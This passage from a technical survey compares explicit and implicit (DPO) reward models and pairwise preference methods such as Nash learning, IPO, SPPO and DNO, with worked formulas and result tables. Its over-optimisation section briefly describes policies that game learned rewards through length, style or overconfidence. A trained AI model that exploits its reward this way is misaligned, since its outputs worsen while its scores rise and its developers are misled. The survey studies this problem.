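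| Training data | Familiar data, explicit | Familiar data, implicit | Shifted data, explicit | Shifted data, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 77.7% | 79.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6% | 72.3% | 66.8% | 63.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5% | 78.8% | 67.9% | 65.4% |

On familiar data, the explicit model did better in 52 per cent of the comparisons, so neither kind had a clear advantage. On shifted data, the explicit model did better in over 90 per cent. Across the shifted tests, the implicit model was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

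The 90 per cent figure makes the explicit model's lead look more uniform than it was. It appears to count training runs, with each run's results averaged over the five shifted datasets, since 52 per cent is 14 of 27 runs (three models, three training sets and three random seeds). With Gemma-2B, the implicit model led in four of the 15 tests on individual shifted datasets, though never by much more than a point. After training on Arena, for example, it did slightly better on Nectar, another chat dataset, but after training on HH-RLHF, which differs more from Nectar, the explicit model led there by 5 points.

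Lin and colleagues also used Gemma-2B to test shifts in prompts and responses separately. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change only the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, generated new answers with two versions of Llama 3, and had GPT-4 judge them. The explicit model did better in both cases.

### Why wording matters more to an implicit reward

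Razin and colleagues offer an explanation in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, the study that included the route-finding test. An explicit model scores a representation of the whole response that largely reflects its meaning. An implicit model adds up how probable each token was given the tokens before it, so its reward depends on the exact tokens.

The researchers worked out how one training step changes the reward of a response outside the training data. To keep the algebra manageable, they assumed that training changes only the last layer: the list of weights u in an explicit model, and the output matrix in an implicit one. The hidden representations h stay fixed. Suppose the model takes a step on one preference pair for prompt x, with learning rate η. The explicit reward of some other response y′ to a prompt x′ then changes by

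Δr(x′, y′) = η · g · h(x′, y′) · [h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected)],

where g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ordering of the pair. The reward rises if the new response's representation is more like the chosen one's than the rejected one's. Say the chosen response is at (1, 0), the rejected one at (0, 1), and a rewording of the chosen response at (0.9, 0.2). The product is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so with η = 0.1 and g = 0.5 the rewording gains 0.035, even if it shares no words with the original.

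For an implicit model the change is, to a close approximation,

Δr(x′, y′) = η · g · β² · [S(chosen) − S(rejected)].

Each S compares every token a of the new response with every token b of the training response. It multiplies the similarity of the two contexts, h(text before a) · h(text before b), by a coefficient ρ and adds up the results. The coefficient is

ρ(a, b) = 1[a = b] − P(a | text before b) − P(b | text before a) + Σ P(v | text before a) · P(v | text before b),

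where 1[a = b] is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. When the tokens match, ρ is positive and the implicit model behaves much like the explicit one. When they differ, ρ can be negative, and it tends to be negative when either token would have fitted in the other's place. Synonyms often do.

For example, suppose a prompt has one-word answers and the model is trained to prefer "yes" to "no". Before training, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.3, "no" 0.1 and "never" 0.1. All four words follow the same prompt, so their contexts are identical and only ρ matters.

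| Word | ρ with the chosen "yes" | ρ with the rejected "no" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.36 | −0.24 | 0.60 |
| certainly | −0.44 | −0.04 | −0.40 |
| never | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.40 |
| no | −0.24 | 1.16 | −1.40 |

The step correctly raises the reward of "yes" and lowers that of "no". But it lowers the rewards of "certainly" and "never" by the same amount, so the model doesn't learn which of them agrees with "yes". On its own, the push towards "yes" lowers the probability of "certainly" more than that of "never", because "certainly" started with a higher probability.

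Razin and colleagues prove that this happens in general, under four main conditions: the hidden representations stay fixed, all training responses are one token long, both models can fit the training pairs perfectly, and the learning rate is small enough. The implicit model's accuracy is then exactly 50 per cent on any pair of tokens that never appeared as training responses, however long it trains. Training changes the output matrix only for tokens that appear as responses. All other tokens keep their initial vectors, so the gap between the rewards of any two of them stays at zero.

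Training moves the explicit model's weights towards those that separate the chosen from the rejected training representations by the widest margin. The theorem guarantees only that the model will eventually order correctly every new pair that these widest-margin weights order correctly. If the network's representations did not distinguish agreement from disagreement, the explicit model would fail too.

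One-token answers are an extreme case, because two long answers to the same question usually share many tokens. The theorem also assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed, but real training changes them. It therefore doesn't establish how much the weakness matters in practice, so the researchers dropped both assumptions in their experiments.

### Reworded answers

Their controlled test used statements that a language model could agree or disagree with. They wrote four agreeing responses, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: never", and trained reward models on 80 statements to prefer agreement. At test time, they replaced the responses with rewordings such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The accuracies below are averaged over four starting models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

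| Responses | Statements | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Training or new | 100% | 100% |
| New wording | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| New wording | New | 100% | 1.9% |

An accuracy of 2 per cent is far worse than guessing and means that the implicit models almost always gave the disagreeing answer a higher reward. That fits the negative coefficients in the formula, but the choice of phrases may have contributed. The reworded agreeing answers begin with "My", as do half of the disagreeing answers in the training data. A model that had learned to make "My" less likely as an opening would give the reworded agreeing answers a lower reward for that reason alone. It would still be relying on superficial wording, but other rewordings might produce a smaller reversal.

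The larger test used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The researchers trained one group of reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. For the chat models, they used GPT-4.1 to reword the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. They checked 40 rewordings by hand, and 39 kept the original meaning.

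| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Familiar | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New domains (mathematics and code) | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Familiar | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Same domain, different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New domains (chat and code) | 50.5% | 51.7% |

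The explicit models were more accurate on reworded responses, as the theory predicts. Among the chat tests, their lead was largest for English rewordings, at 68.7 against 57.9 per cent. But they lost more accuracy than the implicit models when the wording changed, 8.7 points against 4.4, and stayed ahead because they had started with a larger lead. The mathematics results are a clearer sign of a specific weakness in the implicit models, since both kinds began at 97 per cent and only the implicit models fell to near chance. However, that test used another dataset of mathematics solutions (part of the RewardBench benchmark), not controlled rewordings, so the solutions may have differed in more than their wording.

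Razin and colleagues also tested whether two other differences between the models explained the gap, using only Llama-3.1-8B. An implicit reward uses the representations at every position in the response, and those of partial text could be misleading. But the gap remained when they trained an explicit model on the average of all the response's representations. It also remained when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

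A third kind of model shows that the separate scoring layer isn't essential either. It is given a question, an answer and a request to say whether the answer is correct, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the word "Yes". Like an implicit model, it uses the ordinary output matrix, but it computes the reward after processing the response. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 71.4 per cent on familiar data and 66.6 per cent on reworded or translated responses, much closer to the explicit scorer than to the implicit one.

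### Where the two studies conflict

Both studies find that explicit models rank chat responses better under distribution shift. They seem to disagree about new domains, and also about familiar data, where Lin and colleagues report nearly equal performance and Razin and colleagues report a 10.6-point lead for explicit models.

On familiar data, the studies differ mostly in the size of the explicit models' lead. On UltraFeedback, the dataset they share, the explicit version also led in the earlier study, by 2.7 points for Gemma-2B and 2.6 for Gemma-7B, while the two versions of Mistral-7B tied. The earlier study's overall results were even because they averaged these scores with those for Arena and HH-RLHF, where some implicit models were ahead.

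The amount of training data could explain much of the remaining difference. Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 2,000 in the later study. Razin and colleagues regard a test on familiar data as a mild change of wording, since unseen responses make similar points in different words. A small training set covers fewer wordings, which should hurt implicit models most. The reported accuracies fit this explanation. With 2,000 pairs, implicit models scored 65 per cent and explicit models 75 per cent. With 100,000 pairs, implicit models scored between 75 and 82 per cent and explicit models between 78 and 83 per cent. The starting models also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

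The two teams define a shift to a new domain differently. Lin and colleagues consider whether the prompts, the responses or both come from a new source, while Razin and colleagues consider whether the wording or the subject has changed. Most of Lin and colleagues' shifted data is still English chat, question answering or summarisation, which is more like a change of wording than a move from chat to code. The different definitions can therefore explain much of the apparent conflict, but not the opposite results that the teams got on the mathematics and code parts of RewardBench after training reward models on UltraFeedback. The table adds Lin and colleagues' results for their other two training sets.

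| Study | Training data | Approximate number of pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues, six models | UltraFeedback | 2,000 | 63% | 78% |
| Lin and colleagues, Gemma-2B | Arena | 22,000 | 62% | 74% |
| Lin and colleagues, Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 83% | 72% |
| Lin and colleagues, Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 115,000 | 70% | 65% |

Implicit models did better after training on the two smaller sets, and explicit models did better after training on the two larger ones. These four results come from different data and models, so they can't establish that the size of the training set caused the difference. If size does matter, it's probably not because an explicit model has to learn new scoring weights from scratch, since the model that answers "Yes" has no new weights and also did poorly on the new domains, at 62 per cent. Training both kinds from the same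 starting model, on 2,000 pairs and on 100,000, would test the effect of size directly.

Razin and colleagues' theory predicts only that explicit models should lose their special advantage when the subject changes. It doesn't explain why implicit models would pull ahead, and the researchers leave that question open. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* rates generalisation to unfamiliar data as "strong" for classic RLHF and "weak" for DPO. Those ratings are too simple for the reward models themselves, since the explicit models in these studies got roughly a third of the shifted pairs wrong and implicit models beat them in some domains.

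### Generating and verifying

A rival explanation is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Swamy and colleagues argued in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that this is why DPO usually trains worse policies than RLHF does. Other researchers had suggested a similar reason for the difference in ranking accuracy. They argued that an explicit model only has to recognise good answers, while an implicit model is also a policy and must learn to write them. If writing them is harder, the implicit model should rank less accurately.

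Razin and colleagues show that the last step doesn't follow. Suppose an implicit reward model gives every correct answer a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one, and so ranks perfectly. They prove that this is possible even if

P(correct answer under the policy) ≤ P(correct answer under the reference model) · e^(δ/β).

The proof constructs such a policy by multiplying the reference probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β), then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to one. Ranking accuracy requires only that δ be above zero, so the factor can be small. With β = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, it is about 2.7, so a correct answer that is rare under the reference policy remains rare.

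The route-finding experiment described earlier, in which the implicit model ranked almost perfectly, supports this. Each problem had ten points, joined by the ten links of a valid tour and about seven extra links chosen at random. If a network had only one valid tour, listing the points in random order would find it about once in 181,000 attempts. The researchers trained the implicit model on 1,000 networks and tested it on 200 more. They sampled one route from it for each of the 1,200 networks, and none of the routes was valid. The pattern was the same with other values of β and the learning rate.

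This is strong evidence against the claim that an implicit model must learn to generate before it can rank, but it does not refute Swamy and colleagues' claim about policies. RLHF might still train better policies because it first learns an easy checking task, then uses the result to guide the search for good answers. Razin and colleagues accept this possibility, and add that DPO's reliance on superficial wording could also help explain why the policies differ.

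### Matching a response to what the user wants

The benchmark *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests a different kind of generalisation, whether reward models account for differences in what users want. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four acceptable responses that varied in formality, length and technical detail. Models then wrote a prompt to suit each response, such as a request for a legal definition of armed robbery or for an explanation that would hold teenagers' attention. A reward model succeeds if it prefers the response that fits the prompt.

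The 24 reward-model set-ups tested include an explicit and an implicit model from the Tulu 3 family, both based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Measure | Tulu 3 explicit | Tulu 3 implicit (DPO) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice between two responses | 62.7% | 55.4% | 50% |
| Correct choice among four responses | 39.3% | 31.1% | 25% |

The explicit model's lead agrees with the earlier results on chat, but this comparison is less controlled because the two models share a base network but differ in their data and training. The gap may therefore not come from the form of the reward. RMGAP rewords prompts, not responses, so it doesn't test the weakness that Razin and colleagues identified. Having a separate scorer doesn't guarantee a good result either. RM-Mistral-7B, another explicit model in the benchmark, did no better than guessing, with 50.0 per cent on pairs and 25.2 per cent on groups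 of four.

### What ranking accuracy leaves out

Ranking accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the difference. If all the responses that a policy samples get nearly the same reward, the policy has little to learn from, even if the responses are ranked correctly. Earlier work by some of the same researchers proved that low reward variance slows this kind of training.

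Razin and colleagues therefore also measured the *reward margin*, the absolute difference between the rewards of the two responses in a pair. They divided each margin by the standard deviation of that model's rewards over the whole test set, because explicit and implicit rewards have different scales. If two rewards differ by 1 and the standard deviation is 2, the normalised margin is 0.5. After training on UltraFeedback, explicit models had average normalised margins of 1.01 on familiar data, 0.98 on reworded or translated responses and 0.81 on new domains. The figures for implicit models were 0.81, 0.76 and 0.73.

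A larger margin helps only if the model ranks the right response higher. The measure ignores the sign of the difference, so a large margin counts the same whichever response the model prefers. On RewardBench's mathematics problems, the explicit models had an average margin of 1.09 but an accuracy of only 51 per cent. A policy trained on those rewards would get a strong signal in favour of the wrong response almost half the time.

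Two reward models can rank every response identically and still train different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. For example, suppose three responses have equal probability under the reference model and β is 1. If one reward model scores them 2, 1 and 0, and another scores them 2, 1.9 and 0, the formula for the optimal policy in RLHF gives the top response a probability of about 0.67 with the first model and 0.49 with the second.

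| Response | Score, model A | Policy trained on A | Score, model B | Policy trained on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 67% | 2 | 49% |
| Middle | 1 | 24% | 1.9 | 44% |
| Worst | 0 | 9% | 0 | 7% |

Both models have perfect ranking accuracy if this is the true order. But if the middle response is a fluent answer with a serious error, the policy trained on model B gives that answer almost twice as often.

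The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy with it. Lin and colleagues did this with iterative DPO. They first trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback with DPO, then sampled eight responses to each prompt in a new set. For the next round of training, they used the responses with the highest and lowest rewards as the chosen and rejected ones. One version used an explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback, and the other used the implicit reward of the first DPO policy. The table gives each policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

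| Reward model | Before training | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The two rounds added 3.8 points with the explicit reward and 1.0 with the implicit one. This suggests that a difference of a few points in ranking accuracy can matter more once a model is trained on the rankings, although the result comes from a single small model. The result also suggests a practical compromise of training with DPO but labelling new responses with a separate scorer.

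### Over-optimisation

A policy trained heavily on a learned reward can keep raising its score while its answers get worse. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, and it is a problem of generalisation because training changes the responses the reward model has to score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward model's generalisation gap as the difference between how well it predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's own responses. A test set of existing responses measures only the first of these.

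A policy trained with an explicit reward can find loopholes by sampling, because training reinforces any response that scores too highly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* cites studies that find reward hacking with both explicit and implicit rewards, typically through shortcuts such as greater length or a particular style.

Ordinary DPO samples no responses during training, so it can't search for text that scores higher than it should. But the policy can still fit shortcuts in the preference pairs, such as a tendency for the longer response to win. Long training can also cause the likelihood displacement described earlier, and in Pipano and colleagues' experiment, DPO's summaries got worse over repeated passes through the data. Iterative DPO with an implicit reward brings the search back, because it repeatedly selects the samples which that reward scores highest. None of these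 studies measures which kind of reward is over-optimised sooner under equal conditions, so the explicit model's better ranking accuracy is not evidence that it resists over-optimisation better.

Fixing one known fault in a reward model can expose another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and an explicit reward model, subtracting a penalty for every token to discourage long answers. The answers became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers attribute this to the reward model also favouring confident answers, which the policy began to produce once longer answers no longer increased its reward.

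Ranking accuracy could not have revealed this in advance. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the fault elsewhere or lowers the true quality of the policy's answers. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in the set, because the damage occurs in responses that only the new policy produces. They recommend optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward, by best-of-n or further training, and measuring how the length, confidence and sycophancy of the policies' answers change. Evaluations of implicit rewards also have to include responses from the policies those rewards train.

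## Pointwise scores and pairwise preference models: what each can express

Explicit and implicit reward models both give each response a score, which ranks all the responses to a prompt from worst to best. People's preferences do not always fit a single ranking. A pairwise preference model can represent preferences that no set of scores can, but it does not define a highest-scoring response.

### The formal definition

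For a prompt *x* and two responses, A and B, a pairwise preference model outputs P(A ≻ B | x), which *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* interprets as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers A to B. The probabilities for the two orders must sum to one:

P(A ≻ B | x) + P(B ≻ A | x) = 1.

If A beats B with probability 0.7, then B must beat A with probability 0.3, and every response beats itself with probability 1/2. A language model that reads the two responses one after the other may break this rule, because its prediction can depend on which comes first.

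A Bradley–Terry score is a special case. It satisfies the rule because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, but it also imposes a much stronger condition, which is easiest to see in log-odds. Let s(A, B) = log [P(A ≻ B) / P(B ≻ A)]. Under Bradley–Terry, s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B), so for any three responses

s(A, B) + s(B, C) + s(C, A) = 0,

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A general preference model need not satisfy this. For ten responses it can choose 45 probabilities freely, one per pair, while a score model has only nine free numbers (ten scores, minus the arbitrary zero point).

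Preferences can violate the stronger condition even when the majority order is clear. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.7. Each log-odds is 0.85, so Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C with probability σ(1.69) = 0.84. If A actually beats C with probability 0.7, the order is still A, B, C, but no scores reproduce all three probabilities.

### A cycle made by consistent people

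The best-known failure of scores is a cycle. Suppose three annotators rank the same three responses, each in a different order.

| Annotator | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Second | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Third | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Share preferring the majority choice | | A, 2/3 | B, 2/3 | C, 2/3 |

Each annotator is consistent, so a separate set of scores could describe each one exactly. But a randomly chosen annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3, a pattern called a *Condorcet cycle*. Each of the three log-odds is log 2 ≈ 0.69, so they sum to 2.08, not zero.

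A Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of all three comparisons gives the three responses equal scores, because their places in the cycle are interchangeable. It therefore predicts a probability of 1/2 for every pair. Its average loss is 0.6931, compared with 0.6365 for a model that outputs the true probabilities.

Suppose the data contain only A–B and B–C comparisons. The pointwise model fits both perfectly by scoring A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. This puts A 1.39 above C, so the model predicts that A beats C with probability σ(1.39) = 0.8, when the true probability is 1/3. Testing on more A–B and B–C pairs would not reveal the error. A pairwise model trained on the same data could also get A–C wrong, but further training on A–C comparisons could correct it without worsening its predictions for the other two pairs.

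Scores also depend on how often each response appears in the data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that if both responses in each pair come from the same distribution, the fitted scores reproduce each response's average probability of winning against that distribution. The table applies this result to the cycle.

| Share of A, B and C in the data | Average win rate of A | of B | of C | Order of the fitted scores |
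|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 50% | 56% | 44% | B, A, C |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50% | 46% | 54% | C, A, B |

The ranking reverses between the two rows even though the annotators are the same. A pairwise model's target for a given pair does not depend on the mix. "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" therefore predicts that preference models will need less retraining as the policy changes, but notes that a model trained on limited data will still be less accurate for responses that are rare in that data.

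### What "best" means without a score

When responses have scores, the best one is the one with the highest score. A natural candidate without scores is a *Condorcet winner*, a response that beats every other one more than half the time. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if there is no Condorcet winner, the preferences must contain a cycle. Preferences with a cycle can still have a Condorcet winner, because one response may beat all the others while the others form a cycle.

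The three annotators' cycle has no Condorcet winner, but it does have a best policy. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the average probability that a response drawn from policy π beats one drawn from policy π′. Nash learning looks for the policy π* whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

π* = argmax over π of [ minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ].

This is a *Nash equilibrium* of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee winning more than half the time, and π* guarantees winning at least half.

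| Policy | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| A half the time, B and C a quarter each | 50% | 54% | 46% | 46% |
| A, B and C equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The equilibrium is the uniform mixture, which gives each user one of the three answers at random, not a blend of them. If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always gives that response, at least when the game has no drift penalty. If Bradley–Terry also holds, the winner is the highest-scoring response, so the two approaches agree.

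### Nash learning step by step

Nash learning from human feedback needs two datasets: preference pairs to train the preference model, and unlabeled prompts to train the policy (*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026).

1. Train a preference model. For summaries, the researchers showed a language model a text and two summaries, asked it to output 1 or 2, and trained its answer to match the human choice.
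2. Pick a prompt and sample two responses, A from the current policy π and B from an opponent policy.
3. Ask the preference model for P(A ≻ B | x).
4. Change the probability of A in proportion to

P(A ≻ B | x) − 1/2 − τ log [π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)],

where τ sets the strength of the drift penalty. Then repeat from step 2.

Suppose A wins with probability 0.7, τ is 0.05 and the log-ratio is 2. The weight is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so A becomes more likely. If the policy had drifted to a log-ratio of 6, the weight would be 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and A would become less likely even though it usually wins. The drift penalty applies to both players, and the researchers prove that the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium.

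The choice of opponent matters. If the policy plays against itself, training can go round in circles: a policy that favours A learns to favour C, then B, then A again. In many such methods only the average of all the past policies converges, and storing many copies of a large language model is expensive. The researchers' main algorithm, Nash-MD, instead uses a mixture of the current policy and the reference model, with probabilities proportional to

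π(y | x)^(1−β) · π_ref(y | x)^β.

β sets the reference model's share of the mixture. For example, if only two tokens are possible, the policy might give the first a probability of 0.8 (odds of 4) and the reference model might give it 0.2 (odds of 1/4). With β = 0.25, the mixture's odds are 4^0.75 · (1/4)^0.25 = 2, which is a probability of 0.67. In practice the researchers mix the two models token by token, which is not quite the same as mixing the probabilities of whole responses.

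Nash-MD's latest policy provably converges to the equilibrium when policies store a separate probability for every response. The proof does not cover neural networks. After T steps with a suitable learning rate, the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 steps, although actual convergence may be faster.

The researchers then trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and had Google's PaLM 2 compare their summaries. The table shows how often each version of Nash learning beat a policy trained with ordinary RLHF.

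| Opponent during training | β | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0 | 48.9% |
| Mixture | 0.125 | 59.8% |
| Mixture | 0.25 | 51.9% |
| Mixture | 0.375 | 56.1% |
| Mixture | 0.5 | 50.1% |
| Mixture | 0.625 | 43.6% |
| Mixture | 0.75 | 28.4% |
| The reference model | 1 | 14.8% |

The researchers warn against using this result to judge which approach is better. They used separate networks for the reward model and the preference model, which may have differed in quality, and they did not tune the settings for each method. Still, the result suggests that the choice of opponent can matter more than the choice between scores and preferences, since the gap between the best and worst versions of Nash learning is far larger than the best version's lead over RLHF.

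### How IPO, SPPO and DNO differ

IPO, the relative of DPO introduced earlier, uses a fixed opponent instead of one that changes with the policy. Its ideal policy is therefore a best reply to that opponent, not an equilibrium. If the opponent always answered A in the three-way cycle, the best reply without a drift penalty would be to always answer C, which loses to B two times in three.

IPO also responds differently to one-sided preferences. Let g be the implicit reward of response A minus that of response B. Raheja and Pochhi write IPO's loss as (g − 1)² when A is chosen, so it is (g + 1)² when B is chosen. If a share *p* of people prefer A, the average loss is p(g − 1)² + (1 − p)(g + 1)². This is lowest at g = 2p − 1, while DPO's average loss is lowest when g equals the log-odds of *p*.

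| Share preferring A | Gap that minimises DPO's loss | Gap that minimises IPO's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.8 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 |

Many pairs have only one label, so the preference looks unanimous. DPO can always lower its loss on such a pair by widening the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, whereas IPO sets a finite target for the gap.

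Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) is closer to Nash learning. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups it with methods that treat training as a two-player game and optimise preference probabilities directly. The policy plays against itself rather than against Nash-MD's mixture. SPPO does not require a pairwise preference model. Huang and colleagues also ran it with probabilities from Bradley–Terry scores, in which case the game has no cycles.

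Direct Nash optimisation (DNO) trains in rounds. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, distinguish its theoretical version from its practical one. In theory, each round defines a response's reward as its average win rate against the current policy π_t, then sets

π_(t+1)(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · exp(win rate of y / η),

where η controls the size of the step. Take the policy that answers A half the time and B and C a quarter each. The win rates against it are 50, 46 and 54 per cent. With η = 0.1, the next policy gives A 48 per cent, B 16 per cent and C 36 per cent. It has moved towards C, which was winning, and away from B, although the equilibrium calls for equal shares. The guarantee of reaching an equilibrium applies to the average of all the rounds' policies, not to the last one.

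The practical version of DNO replaces win rates with ratings. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, a stronger teacher model adds another, and a language model scores each one against a rubric. DNO then keeps pairs with a large gap in scores and trains on them with the DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference model. Ratings put all the candidates for a prompt in a single order, so the pairs from one round cannot contain a cycle. This version therefore learns from pointwise scores, although DNO was designed for general preferences. Tsai and colleagues note that it does not inherit the theoretical guarantees.

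### How a score can mislead without a cycle

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* also argues that maximising a score can be the wrong goal even when Bradley–Terry describes preferences perfectly. In its example, a poor response scores 0, a decent one log 2 = 0.69 and an excellent one log 9 = 2.20. Under both goals, a policy that is free to choose gives the excellent response every time. But suppose it must give the poor response twice as often as the excellent one.

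| Policy | Average score | Win rate against the other policy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor two-thirds of the time, excellent one-third | 0.73 | 49.5% |
| Always decent | 0.69 | 50.5% |

The first policy has the higher average score, but the second wins more comparisons. This can happen because a very high score can raise the average without limit, while a response can do no better than win every comparison. The difference here is tiny, but more extreme scores widen it. If the mixture's responses score 0 or 30 and average 10, a decent response that scores 9 still wins about two-thirds of the time.

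The example depends on a constraint too odd for a policy to face in practice. But the researchers point out that RLHF's usual drift penalty, when strong, can have a similar effect by holding the policy near the reference model's proportions. Their argument shows that the two goals differ, but winning comparisons isn't always the better goal. A developer who cares how much better the excellent response is may reasonably prefer the average score.

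### Allowing cycles at the cost of a score

A model that reads two responses together needs a separate run for each pair, or 45 runs to compare ten responses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this with a *general preference model*, which runs once per response and outputs a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a score. In the simplest version each vector has two entries, and the log-odds that A beats B are

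s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping A and B flips the sign of the formula's result, so the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A always sum to one. If each response's first entry is its score r and its second entry is 1, the formula gives r(A) − r(B), as in the Bradley–Terry model.

The vectors can represent a cycle if they are drawn as arrows from a common point. The score s is then the product of the arrows' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. Three arrows of length 0.895, set 120 degrees apart, give s = 0.80 × 0.87 = 0.69 for each anticlockwise step round the circle. This log-odds corresponds to a probability of 2/3, which matches the annotators' cycle. Vectors with more entries can represent more complicated patterns, and Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough entries, they can reproduce any table of pairwise log-odds for a finite set of responses.

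This design combines features of pointwise and pairwise models. The network processes each response separately, as a pointwise scorer does, but a response's vector can only be used to rank it against another response. On a test of cyclic preferences that Zhang and colleagues built themselves, the model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. The model also outperformed the Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench, which is a stronger result because that benchmark was not designed around cycles.

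Huang and colleagues found that two-entry vectors cannot represent a case in which people disagree in a cycle about three good answers but all prefer a fourth, D. With these vectors, D beats only answers whose arrows lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. The arrows of a cycle point all round the circle, so D cannot beat every answer in it. Longer vectors can represent this case, but the researchers prove that for any fixed length there is some larger cycle for which no response can beat every member.

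Their remedy is to add an ordinary score:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part.

If D scores 2, the others score 0, and the cyclic part stays between −1 and 1, then D beats each of the others at least 73 per cent of the time, and the others can still form a cycle. On RewardBench 2, this hybrid improved on both Bradley–Terry and the general preference model, for example by 1.23 per cent with Gemma-2B as the starting model.

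### Richer representations expose more disagreement

A score model can distinguish two responses only if its hidden representation does. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that the representation therefore affects how much disagreement the model encounters. They split the model's excess loss, meaning its loss above that of a model with the true probabilities, into two parts. One part comes from information that the representation discards, and the other from preferences that remain visible but that no scores can reproduce exactly (*rationalise*).

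The annotators' cycle illustrates both parts. Suppose a representation cannot distinguish A from C. A beats B with probability 2/3 and C beats B with probability 1/3, so the merged response beats B exactly half the time. The merged preferences contain no cycle and equal scores fit them, so the whole excess loss of 0.0566 comes from lost information. A richer representation that separates all three responses loses no information, but scores cannot fit the cycle among them, so the same 0.0566 now comes from that misfit.

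Dong and colleagues tested this on joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. As the representation grew, the first part of the loss generally fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. The same happened with DPO's implicit rewards.

If a larger representation keeps all the information in a smaller one, a scoring layer can ignore the extra detail, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise with size, given unlimited data and an unrestricted scoring layer. In that case, limits in how the rewards were fitted must explain why the total loss is lowest at an intermediate size and rises after that. The rise isn't a reason to expect a better representation to make a well-trained scorer worse. The firmer conclusion is that improving the representation cannot remove the second part of the loss, whereas a pairwise model can.

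### How often cycles occur, and whether they are noise

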